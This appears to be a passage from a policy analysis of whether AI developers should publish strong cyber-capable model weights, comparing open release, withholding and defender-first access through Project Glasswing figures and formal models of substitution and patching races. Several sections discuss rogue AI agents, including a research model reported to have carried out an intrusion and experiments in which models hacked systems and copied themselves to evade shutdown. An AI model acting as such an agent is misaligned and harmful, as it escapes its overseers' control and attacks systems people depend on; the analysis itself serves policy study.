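He concluded that defenders urgently needed better models, not that developers should stop publishing strong ones. Attackers now had a nearly frontier-level model that nobody could monitor, while many defenders could not use Mythos, which runs on servers where staff watch for misuse around the clock. He wanted companies' security teams and the vendors who build products for them to have the best models, even if attackers sometimes got access to the hosted models too.

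His July essay proposes that developers make their strongest cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. He argues that attackers won't rely heavily on a monitored service, so wide hosted access gives defenders an "unfair advantage". He is arguing against withholding in the stricter sense, and he accepts that the advantage comes from keeping the weights private.

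Saxe also wants American laboratories to release stronger open-weight models, but his reason is the risk of relying on Chinese ones. He asks readers to imagine that 80% of the AI work in liberal democracies runs on models the Chinese government indirectly controls, and that those models are executing commands on everyone's servers. He thinks this danger far outweighs the help that American open weights would give attackers. Huang disputes this danger, calling it a misconception that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing access to a company's systems, since companies can customize the model and run it in a closed environment.

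Even if Saxe is right, American laboratories could deal with much of the problem by publishing models about as good as the best Chinese open ones. Companies would have an alternative they trusted, and attackers would gain little that they couldn't already download. The concern about Chinese models is therefore a weak reason to publish much stronger ones.

Many of the repairs Saxe recommends don't require a frontier model. They include fixing administration pages exposed to the internet, missing two-step login, old software with known flaws, and accounts with more privileges than they need.

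### What different defenders would gain

Open release would give security teams outside the vetted lists a capable model they can use immediately. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* argues that, because the best defensive systems are unreleased or need advance approval, defenders should treat open models as their foundation rather than a fallback. The obstacle is hardware. Saxe says GLM-5.2 runs on eight H200 chips, and expects compressed versions to need less. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* objects that most corporate security teams have neither the GPUs nor the skill to host a model themselves, whereas Hugging Face had both. A team without its own chips can pay another company to run an open-weight model for it. That should avoid most refusals, but the team would have to send its confidential logs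 to that company.

Researchers have the clearest need for the weights themselves. They can't properly study how a model represents a dangerous request, or whether its safeguards survive retraining, through a chat window. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists better safety oversight among the benefits of openness, and says that the benefit grows when developers also share training data and code, which most don't. This research also helps the developers of closed models, which can have the same flaws that researchers find in open ones. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026) complains that the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive laboratories. He argues that if AI could threaten the whole species, more of those scientists should be working on the problem.

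How much researchers lose from withholding depends on what they are studying. They can probably use last year's model to investigate why refusal training is so easy to undo, but they need the newest models to learn how those models behave as agents, which is the research most relevant to rogue agents. A developer could give selected researchers deeper access to a closed model, but it would then be choosing who can scrutinize that model closely.

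Small security firms could build products on an open-weight model. They could retrain it on malware samples, run it inside a customer's network, and know that their supplier can't suddenly withdraw it or become their competitor. One firm's product may protect hundreds of customers, which is why Saxe wants vendors to have the best models.

A small hosting company would probably benefit mostly through such vendors, since it is unlikely to have eight spare H200 GPUs or anyone with time to run them. If Zhuo and colleagues are right about where attackers will turn next, it may still need the help badly. The letter mentions startups and "main street businesses" but gives no example of a small firm that protected itself with an open model.

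### What happens to demand when access is closed

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk to where fewer people can see it. He says that users turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers, or tools their employers have banned, and that poorer countries lose the most because they can't train their own models. He cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs.

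Some of his evidence is only loosely related to open weights. He mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but the first involves chips rather than weights, and many of the tools in the second are presumably hosted services. His comparison with encryption is more relevant. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and failed, partly because software is easy to copy. That precedent suggests that governments will struggle to contain weights once somebody has published them, but it doesn't show that companies can't keep unpublished weights private.

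Gomes also wants conditions on openness. He would build controls into AI chips, under an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The chips would record large training runs, check in regularly, and run the most capable models only as registered copies. Under this last rule, a rogue agent couldn't simply copy itself onto another machine with these chips. But Gomes acknowledges that chips without the controls will stay in use for years. And if a model needs registered hardware, Delangue couldn't run it without permission. Gomes also accepts that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities.

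Zhuo and colleagues hold a similar belief, that safeguards fail against anyone who controls an open-weight model, and conclude that defenders have to learn to attack. Most defensive tools look for flaws but don't predict which ones an intruder will exploit or how. An AI agent trained to break into systems could show defenders this in advance, as the people companies hire to test their security already do.

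Zhuo and colleagues want to keep the attacking agents in audited, isolated test environments rather than release them openly, and to release abilities in stages according to how dangerous they are. Developers would use what the attacking agents learn to train separate defensive agents, which they could then distribute widely. This separation is attractive, but it is doubtful how well it would hold if developers published the defensive agents' weights. As Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning is cheap, and a model that can repair flaws has much of the knowledge an intruder needs.

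### The same weights can run a rogue agent

A model published for defenders is also available to rogue agents. Futurum Group makes the same point when it calls open models "defensive assets, not exclusive ones". Supporters of open release have several replies to this objection.

In a statement quoted by Semafor, Nvidia says developers should combine openness with strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and rules against misuse. Evaluating a model before release would help, because the developer can still decide not to release it. Safeguards inside the model offer poor protection, because whoever runs it can remove them.

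Stopping a rogue agent depends less on the total number of good AIs than on whether one of them is protecting the machine the agent is trying to enter. Good AIs could outnumber bad ones, as Altman once said they would, and still leave that machine unprotected. Publishing a model lets people set up this protection, but they still have to do it.

A better argument is that withholding a model does little if intruders can download a substitute. But this applies only to models no stronger than those already available for download, and the case for withholding doesn't depend on those. For a stronger model, supporters of open release have to argue that defenders will make better use of it than intruders will, or that a substitute would have arrived almost as soon anyway.

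### The signatories' interests

Critics also point out that many supporters of open release make money from it. Huang told Axios that free AI should be great for chips and data centers. Tom's Hardware notes that none of the letter's first signatories sells access to a closed frontier model. Forlini mentions that Delangue's business is built around open-source AI, and The Next Web reports that he has predicted open models will be "kings" of a huge market in AI cybersecurity.

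Supporters can reply that Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, even though cheap open models compete with their products. This helps the supporters' case only a little, since signing committed the companies to nothing. The Linux Foundation is a better example because it isn't a model or chip company. In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), it backs the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched three days after the letter to develop shared defensive tools. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia asks governments and businesses to invest in attack simulators and other tools for testing AI systems. Most of these tools would help defenders whichever models they run.

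Supporters of open release with the least obvious financial stake tend to ask for less than full openness. Gomes wants controls built into the chips. Zhuo and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, want the most dangerous agents kept in isolation.

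## The case for giving defenders access first

A developer can withhold a model from the public at first, let selected defenders use it to repair what they can, and widen access later. Supporters of this policy, called defender-first access, mostly assume that strong models will spread whatever anyone does, and they want the most important software repaired before that happens.

### Why a temporary lead might be enough

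*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the harm from an AI system in steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Withholding a model interferes with the spread. The paper calls whatever reduces the damage after a capability has spread "adaptation". If an intruder has a model that can find the flaw in a small hosting company's file-transfer program, cloud companies can still refuse to rent the intruder computing power. The hosting company can patch the program, and it can keep backups so that a successful attack does its customers less harm.

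They think adaptation will matter more over time because restrictions get harder to maintain. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They recommend staged release because it gives everyone else time to adapt, and they want defenders to use any capability lead.

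In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why the restriction can only be temporary. A government that wants to slow down whoever is building the most advanced AI can watch for enormous computing clusters. But keeping a particular ability from criminals, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets harder every year because that ability needs less and less computing power. Toner therefore proposes treating the period before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", much the same as the preparation time that AISI values. Delaying open releases lengthens the buffer, and so does better forecasting, which lets people start work earlier. Much of the work she has in mind, such as training infrastructure operators and planning for recovery, doesn't need AI.

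Toner says her argument is about misuse, not AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Her argument still applies to patching flaws, since rogue agents and criminals exploit the same ones. Learning from early attacks is less dependable, however, against an agent that can copy itself.

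*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), turned the idea into a strategy for developers called "differential access". According to the IAPS summary, developers would actively promote lower-risk abilities to everyone and control the distribution of medium-risk ones, giving certain defenders priority. They would deny access to the riskiest abilities by default, but would still put defenders first. The report suggested small coalitions between AI developers and organizations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic formed one with all three a year later.

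Özcan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to weights, arguing that developers should open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. For a risky model with clear scientific value, a developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with patient data. Or it could offer a sandbox, a closed environment where researchers can experiment without getting the weights. The sandbox looks like the better option because the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked after Meta shared them with approved researchers. Özcan and colleagues also ask whether some future models will never be safe to open, and accept that keeping those closed may be safest. Developers can therefore give defenders access first and later offer a model widely as a hosted service without publishing the weights.

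### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put the policy into practice with Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

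In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says many were in fields mostly absent from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic selected organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organizations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

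One partner, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws and considered 400 of them serious. Another, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's May update. This is some of the best public evidence that a stronger model helps defenders, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws from the project between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based its figures on a survey of only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

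### How many flaws anyone has fixed

Nobody outside the project can tell how many of those 129,000 flaws still exist. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly, so outsiders can measure only Anthropic's separate work on open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running tally of that work across all its Claude models.

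| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a firm reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws they knew about from these reports, and not every user will have installed the patches. The share for serious flaws was similar in May, at 75 of 530. Anthropic said then that more patches would arrive as the usual 90 days for repairs ran out, but that several maintainers were badly overstretched and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

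Even if all 629 patches came after the April launch, the pace is only about 90 a month, and the other 4,458 reports would take four years to patch. The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, often because maintainers wanted them that way, and some of these won't describe real flaws. Other reports are recent, because Anthropic opened a new scanning service for open-source projects in October.

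VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives even worse figures. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. According to KIberblick, the totals differ because VulnCheck counted the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. VulnCheck also takes a jump in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump is mostly evidence of poor record-keeping.

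VulnCheck's complaint about quality is harder to dismiss. It reports that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a huge number of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as low-severity, with nine still waiting. KIberblick couldn't check this count, but it cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Every false or exaggerated report takes time that a volunteer could have spent on a real flaw.

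VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws before anyone exploited them, which was the purpose of the project. The count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic expects people to trust figures it won't support with details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that people can later confirm what it had found. But until the details are published, outsiders have to take its word for how serious the flaws are.

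Defenders fix flaws much faster when they own the code. In May, Anthropic said that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with its Claude Security tool, which then ran on Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies fixing their own code without waiting for volunteers. Careful checking seems to help too. KIberblick, which has an interest here because it runs a small scanning project, sent 120 reports to 15 open-source projects, each with evidence that the flaw was real, and 80% of the flaws now have a fix. Access to the strongest model seems to matter less at this point than having people to check and repair what it finds.

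In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for organizations that help open-source maintainers, SecurityWeek reported. According to the technology news site TNW (2026), the grants will go toward patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work, and designing software to rule out whole classes of attack. The credits pay for using Claude but not for maintainers' time.

### From chosen partners to applications

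In June 2026, Anthropic offered the public a more restricted version named Fable 5, and it has used the names Fable and Mythos since. According to its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

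Security teams apply for access through a program that Anthropic expanded on October 6. The program has three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest one (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
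| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks and building the tools for them | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access has to show a government photo ID and describe their security work. An organization must also confirm basic precautions, such as two-step login. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for background checks and evidence of expertise, such as professional certifications or a record of published flaws. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

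The tiers differ greatly in practice. In one test of 50 cyber tasks, reported by The Hacker News, Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 for people outside the program, 46 for those with Defense Access, and none for those with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. So a small company could use Defense Access, the lowest tier, to investigate an intrusion, but probably not to test its own systems by attacking them.

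OpenAI runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) describe in *Beyond Glasswing* as broader than Glasswing was in its first months. Qualified defenders could get different levels of access to a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, with safeguards matched to each level. OpenAI, which calls its approach "controlled acceleration", proposed extending the program to allied democracies over time.

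Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on which models they can get. Under these programs, Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who gets them. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might be the best home for work like Glasswing in the medium term.

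In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call both companies' programs important but limited, and want a federal effort to expand them. A clearinghouse such as the White House's Gold Eagle, which dates from July 2026, could at least keep several AI companies from sending the same maintainer the same flaw, but someone would still have to write the patch.

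### Whether the partners are the people at risk

Supporters of open release object that the chosen partners aren't the defenders who most need help, and Glasswing's first months support this objection. The eleven named launch partners were all American and included no government agency and only one bank, so a bank in Frankfurt had to hope that its suppliers were among the unnamed partners. Small firms had no realistic way to get access, though volunteer maintainers could apply through a separate program for open-source projects. When the project expanded abroad, Anthropic had to pause the rollout after the government barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*.

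Ee and Kraprayoon, who favor managed access, share much of this concern. They worry about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run old systems and can't compete with banks for security staff. Like Zhuo and colleagues, they think cheap AI attacks could soon reach organizations that skilled attackers used to ignore.

They answer that access should go to the defenders who protect the most exposed organizations and software. Security providers with many customers fit that description, and Anthropic's program is now open to them. With separate approval, their staff can use Claude on a customer's behalf and deliver the finished work. A small hosting company could buy this service without applying for access itself.

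The objection has been weaker since October, because a single employee at that hosting company could now apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in two days. Two days is still too slow for a company that discovers an intruder on a Friday night and hasn't applied in advance. Anthropic also keeps participants' data to watch for misuse, unless their organization has an exemption, so defenders with confidential logs still have a reason to self-host an open-weight model.

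Access alone won't be enough for many organizations. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to help turn models into tools that a water utility can use safely, and to send engineers to install them. Their example is a US health research agency that is spending over $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Open release wouldn't solve this, since a downloaded model takes even more expertise to run.

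### What happens when the model gets out anyway

Supporters of withholding also object that if a developer eventually releases the model, rogue agents will get it too, and defenders will have gained only a delay.

This depends on what the developer releases. Anthropic has said it wants to make Mythos-level abilities generally available on its own servers, where it could still cut off a rogue agent, and defender-first access doesn't require it to publish the weights. But a developer can't stop a competitor from publishing an equally good model. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that controlled access may buy time but is unlikely to last.

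Toner would reply that the ability was going to spread anyway, so what matters is how much defenders fix first. A flaw they have already fixed stays fixed even if an agent later gets the same model. Defenders may also have a better model by then. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but she doesn't want to rely on it.

The open-source figures weaken this reply. An agent with an equally good model can still find a flaw that a defender has reported but nobody has patched. If someone had published the weights of such a model in early November, more than 4,000 of the flaws in Anthropic's reports might still have been unpatched. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this danger to Covid-19 in China. Lockdowns kept the virus out for two years, but too few elderly people got vaccinated, and a devastating wave of deaths followed when the lockdowns ended.

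A developer that planned to publish weights could base its release date on how many important flaws defenders had fixed. Anthropic has instead said that general release depends on the strength of its safeguards, a condition that makes sense only while the model stays hosted.

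## A model of whom withholding delays

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) mathematically models the race between defenders making repairs and attackers looking for a substitute for the withheld model. Withholding may delay a small hosting company longer than it delays a well-funded criminal group, which might steal weights, buy access to a hosted model through an intermediary, or train its own model on the hosted model's outputs.

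### How long each side waits

Commey divides attackers into sophisticated adversaries, who have the means to look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model, and opportunistic adversaries, who mostly act only when access is easy. The distributed defenders are the many maintainers and organizations that the developer hasn't selected for early access. They can't use the model even on the developer's servers, so this is withholding in the stricter sense.

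Each group waits a random time for its substitute. The wait depends on a rate λ (lambda), which is λS for the sophisticated adversaries and λD for the defenders. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average, and its chance of still having no substitute after t years is exp(−λt), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The rate is constant, so a group that has searched for two years without success is as likely to succeed next month as one that started today. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. For example, if a rival's open release has a rate of 0.75 a year and successful theft has a rate of 0.20, the group's total rate is 0.95.

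That total is Commey's baseline value for λS, which implies an average wait of about 13 months. The baseline for λD is 0.70, or about 17 months. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured either rate.

To compare the two groups over the long run, Commey adds up each one's expected time with the capability, counting early access more heavily than late access. The discount rate ρ (rho) sets how much more. At the baseline of 0.35 a year, access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. The total, called discounted access, is

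λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Adversaries get 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 discounted years, and defenders get 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. A group that had the model from the first day would get 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Withholding therefore slows both groups, but the defenders lose about 0.95 discounted years while the adversaries lose about 0.77. Under these assumptions, the adversaries lose less than the defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD.

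### What release adds to each side

A developer deciding whether to publish today may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. Let q be how much the model would add to a group's abilities if the group could use it. Release helps a group at time t only if it wouldn't have found a substitute by then, so the expected gain is

q × exp(−λt).

With baseline rates and q = 1 for both sides, release raises expected capability after one year by 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. The group that is worse at finding substitutes gains more from release.

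Release can also easily help adversaries more than defenders. In one case Commey gives, λS is 0.2 and λD is 1.5, so adversaries would wait five years on average and defenders eight months. After a year, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and only 0.22 to the defenders, a ratio of about 3.7. Supporters of withholding have roughly this situation in mind, where honest users have other good options and dangerous users don't.

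Adversaries can also gain more because the model is more useful to them. Commey's baseline sets q at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, defenders still gain more after a year (0.47 versus 0.43), but adversaries gain more at any point in the first seven months. Which side gains more therefore depends on how far ahead the developer looks.

Opportunistic adversaries have almost no way to get a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and they gain nearly all of q from a release. On the baseline values, the defenders' advantage after a year is less than 0.05. If a unit of capability does as much harm in an attacker's hands as it does good in a defender's, even a small gain by opportunists would cancel that advantage.

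Commey also calculates how quickly sophisticated adversaries would have to find a substitute before open release became the better policy, assuming that harm rises in proportion to capability. The calculation uses a ratio, θ (theta), which is how much worse release would be than control if these adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the most that faster substitution could shift the comparison in release's favor. Release is better when λS exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ). If θ is 0.5, this means adversaries would wait less than about three years on average for a substitute. If θ is 0.9, they would have to wait less than four months. If θ is 1 or more, release is worse however quickly they find substitutes, because the misuse by opportunists and the permanent losses are too large.

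### Whether a head start arrives in time

In Commey's version of defender-first access, the developer publishes the weights after τ (tau) years. The head start succeeds only if the selected defenders finish deploying protection before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Defenders deploy at a rate μ (mu), so they take 1/μ years on average. The chance of success is

μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)).

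The first part is the chance that defenders beat the adversaries if the developer never publishes. The second part reduces that chance to account for the deadline.

At the baseline μ of 2.5, defenders take about five months on average. With a five-month window, they succeed about 55% of the time. A one-year window raises this to 70%, and no window raises it above 72%, because the adversaries sometimes succeed first.

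In a less favorable case, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries take three months (λS = 4). A one-year window then succeeds only about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one does hardly better. Doubling the defenders' speed would nearly double their chance. This is a good reason to treat the patching backlog in open-source software as a more urgent problem than the length of the window.

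The formula describes one representative deployment, but some selected defenders will patch within days and others will never finish. The same window can therefore work for browsers but not for water utilities.

### Comparing four policies

Commey ranks whole policies by welfare, which is the total benefits of access minus the harm from attacks and any one-time losses, such as those from being unable to recall published weights. The units of welfare have no meaning outside the comparison. The harm from attacks grows more than proportionally with adversaries' lead over defenders.

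Commey then repeated the calculation with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed of deployment.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of the 2,048 combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
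| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Defender-first access comes out slightly ahead at the baseline, with a window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. A one-year window gives defenders nearly all of the possible head start, so the case for a longer one probably rests on postponing opportunistic misuse and permanent losses.

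Safeguarded open release is best in 43.6% of the input combinations, but that doesn't mean it has a 43.6% chance of being the right policy. Commey chose a range for each input and spread the combinations evenly across those ranges, without any evidence that one combination is as likely as another. With narrower ranges, controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges, it is best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open release at 33.4%. Many of the winning margins are also tiny. Defender-first access is best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them it wins by less than 0.01.

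The scan is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter. Faster substitution by adversaries has a smaller effect, cutting the share of combinations where controlled access is best from 25.3% to 12.9%. So a critic who proves that skilled attackers can easily get substitutes has answered only part of the case for withholding, which depends at least as much on how many less skilled attackers would start using a published model.

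Supporters of withholding can fairly object to some of the ranges. Controlled access carries no one-time loss at the baseline, but in the scan its loss runs from 0 to 0.65, to cover dangers such as a break-in at the provider. The average is about 0.33, compared with about 0.40 for safeguarded open weights. A hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, probably does not deserve a penalty almost as large as that for a model nobody can recall. Commey also assumes that the more open policies bring greater general benefits, such as privacy and competition, and varies only the size of the difference.

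More importantly, the scan never tests a widely available hosted model. Commey gives controlled access a defensive reach of 0.18, compared with 1.00 for open weights, and keeps both numbers fixed throughout. That fits a model restricted to a few partners. A developer that lets anyone use a model on its servers, while keeping the weights private, should reach far more defenders. The defender-first policy doesn't match Anthropic's plan either, because it ends with the publication of weights and Anthropic has proposed only wider hosted access. The low score for controlled access is therefore evidence against restricting a model to a few partners, but provides little evidence about withholding only the weights.

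### Applying the model to rogue agents

Commey writes about human adversaries and does not apply these formulas to rogue agents. Applying them requires an assumption about where the agent gets its weights, and changing that assumption completely changes the answer.

The case for keeping weights private is strongest when an agent can run only on weights it downloads and nobody else is going to publish an equally good model. The agent's λ is then close to zero, and release gives it almost the full uplift, as it does for opportunistic adversaries.

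Other developers do publish, however, and AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which roughly indicates how long the agent would wait. If the average wait is six months, λ is 2. Release then adds 85% of the full uplift after one month, 61% after three months and 14% after a year. Withholding still makes a large difference to such an agent for a few months, but not for years. A constant rate also describes this kind of wait poorly, because an agent that needs one particular rival to publish gets none of the uplift until that day and all of it afterwards.

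A small hosting company can download the same substitute, so it has the same λ as the agent. If the model is equally useful to both, publication gives an advantage only to whichever can put it to use first. When Commey added delays between publication and effective use, immediate safeguarded release beat defender-first access only if defenders were quicker than sophisticated adversaries. The hosting company is unlikely to be quicker than an agent already running on suitable hardware.

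Suppose instead that the company can use the withheld model on the developer's servers from the first day, while the agent must wait for a substitute. The company's discounted access is then the full 2.86 years, and the agent's, with λ at 2, is 2.43. Withholding the weights can therefore give defenders about five months more discounted access than the agent, provided that they get hosted access and the model doesn't refuse to do their work.

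That lead is useful only if defenders make repairs quickly. Against an agent with a λ of 2, defenders who average five months per repair succeed at most 56% of the time. If they average two years, as maintainers with a four-year backlog might, they succeed at most 20% of the time.

The opposite case is an agent that already runs on the withheld model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal research model mainly carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. Such an agent doesn't need a substitute, so releasing the model adds nothing to its abilities. Withholding the model only hurts defenders against such an agent, because it denies them a model as good as the intruder's.

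Commey analyzes a similar situation, in which a hostile state already has an equally good model. Release is then better if the help to defenders and the other benefits outweigh the additional misuse by opportunists and the permanent losses. On the baseline values, this requires defenders to use the model to reduce harm by about 0.08 units a year, about a seventh of the yearly harm that Commey assumes opportunists would cause with an unrestricted model. So a developer may still have good reasons to withhold the weights, but they concern attackers other than the hostile state.

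Release adds nothing to what this agent can do today, but it could make the agent much harder to stop. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes Palisade Research's self-copying experiment, in which the closed models had to copy an open-weight model because they couldn't transfer their own weights. If its developer shuts it down, an agent in that position can continue only on a weaker model, if at all. If its weights were public, it could keep running at full strength on somebody else's hardware.

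### Two games about release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues more confidently for defender-first access. It models release as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory first decides how long to keep a new model from the attacker. The defender and attacker then race to patch or exploit the same flaws, each responding as well as possible to the other. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users take another nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work out an exploit from the published fix.

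Giving both sides a better model can leave the defender worse off, because the attacker has fewer steps. Landolt and colleagues estimate how often each step succeeds per week with each model. With Claude Opus 4.6, their estimates imply that the attacker needs about 12 weeks on average to have an exploit ready and the defender about 13 to ship a fix. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 7 weeks and the defender 10, so the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender gets Mythos Preview, the defender finishes about a week and a half before the attacker.

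In the full game, the best release policy for Mythos Preview is to give it to the defender alone for 24 weeks. This lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. Withholding the model from both sides provides no protection because it creates no gap between them.

Landolt and colleagues report that some defender-first period was best in 80% to 95% of their simulations, depending on which pair of models they compared. Like Commey's percentages, these depend on the inputs. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results. The length of the defender-first period also depends on how much the laboratory loses from the delay, and Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that.

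The biggest difference from Commey is that Landolt and colleagues' attacker can't get a substitute, so it stays one generation behind until the laboratory releases the new model. This is equivalent to setting λS to zero in Commey's formula. If defenders take five months on average, a 168-day window would then succeed 68% of the time, compared with 37% if λS is 4. Landolt and colleagues are probably right that a lead over attackers is worth more than a better model for everyone, but they assume the lead will last as long as the laboratory wants. None of their three policies covers an agent running on an unreleased model, since that agent is ahead of the defenders from the start.

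*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) helps explain where substitutes come from. In the paper's game, each AI developer wants to be as far ahead of its best competitor as possible. A developer that opens its model gains from outside contributions and a better reputation, but its rivals can learn from the model. The developer therefore opens its model only if it gains more than its best competitor does.

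Suppose, with made-up scores, that a leading developer is at 100 and a trailing one is at 60. If the leader publishes its model, it gains 5 from outside help and its rival gains 15. Its lead shrinks from 40 to 30, so it should keep the model closed. If the trailing developer publishes its model, it also gains 5, but the leader learns little from it and gains only 2. The gap narrows from 40 to 37, so the trailing developer should publish.

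As long as some developers are behind and benefit from openness, λ will stay above zero for anyone who can download a model. But Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare as total scientific progress, and their game has no attackers or defenders, so while it may help predict who will publish, it can't be used to judge whether publishing is safe.

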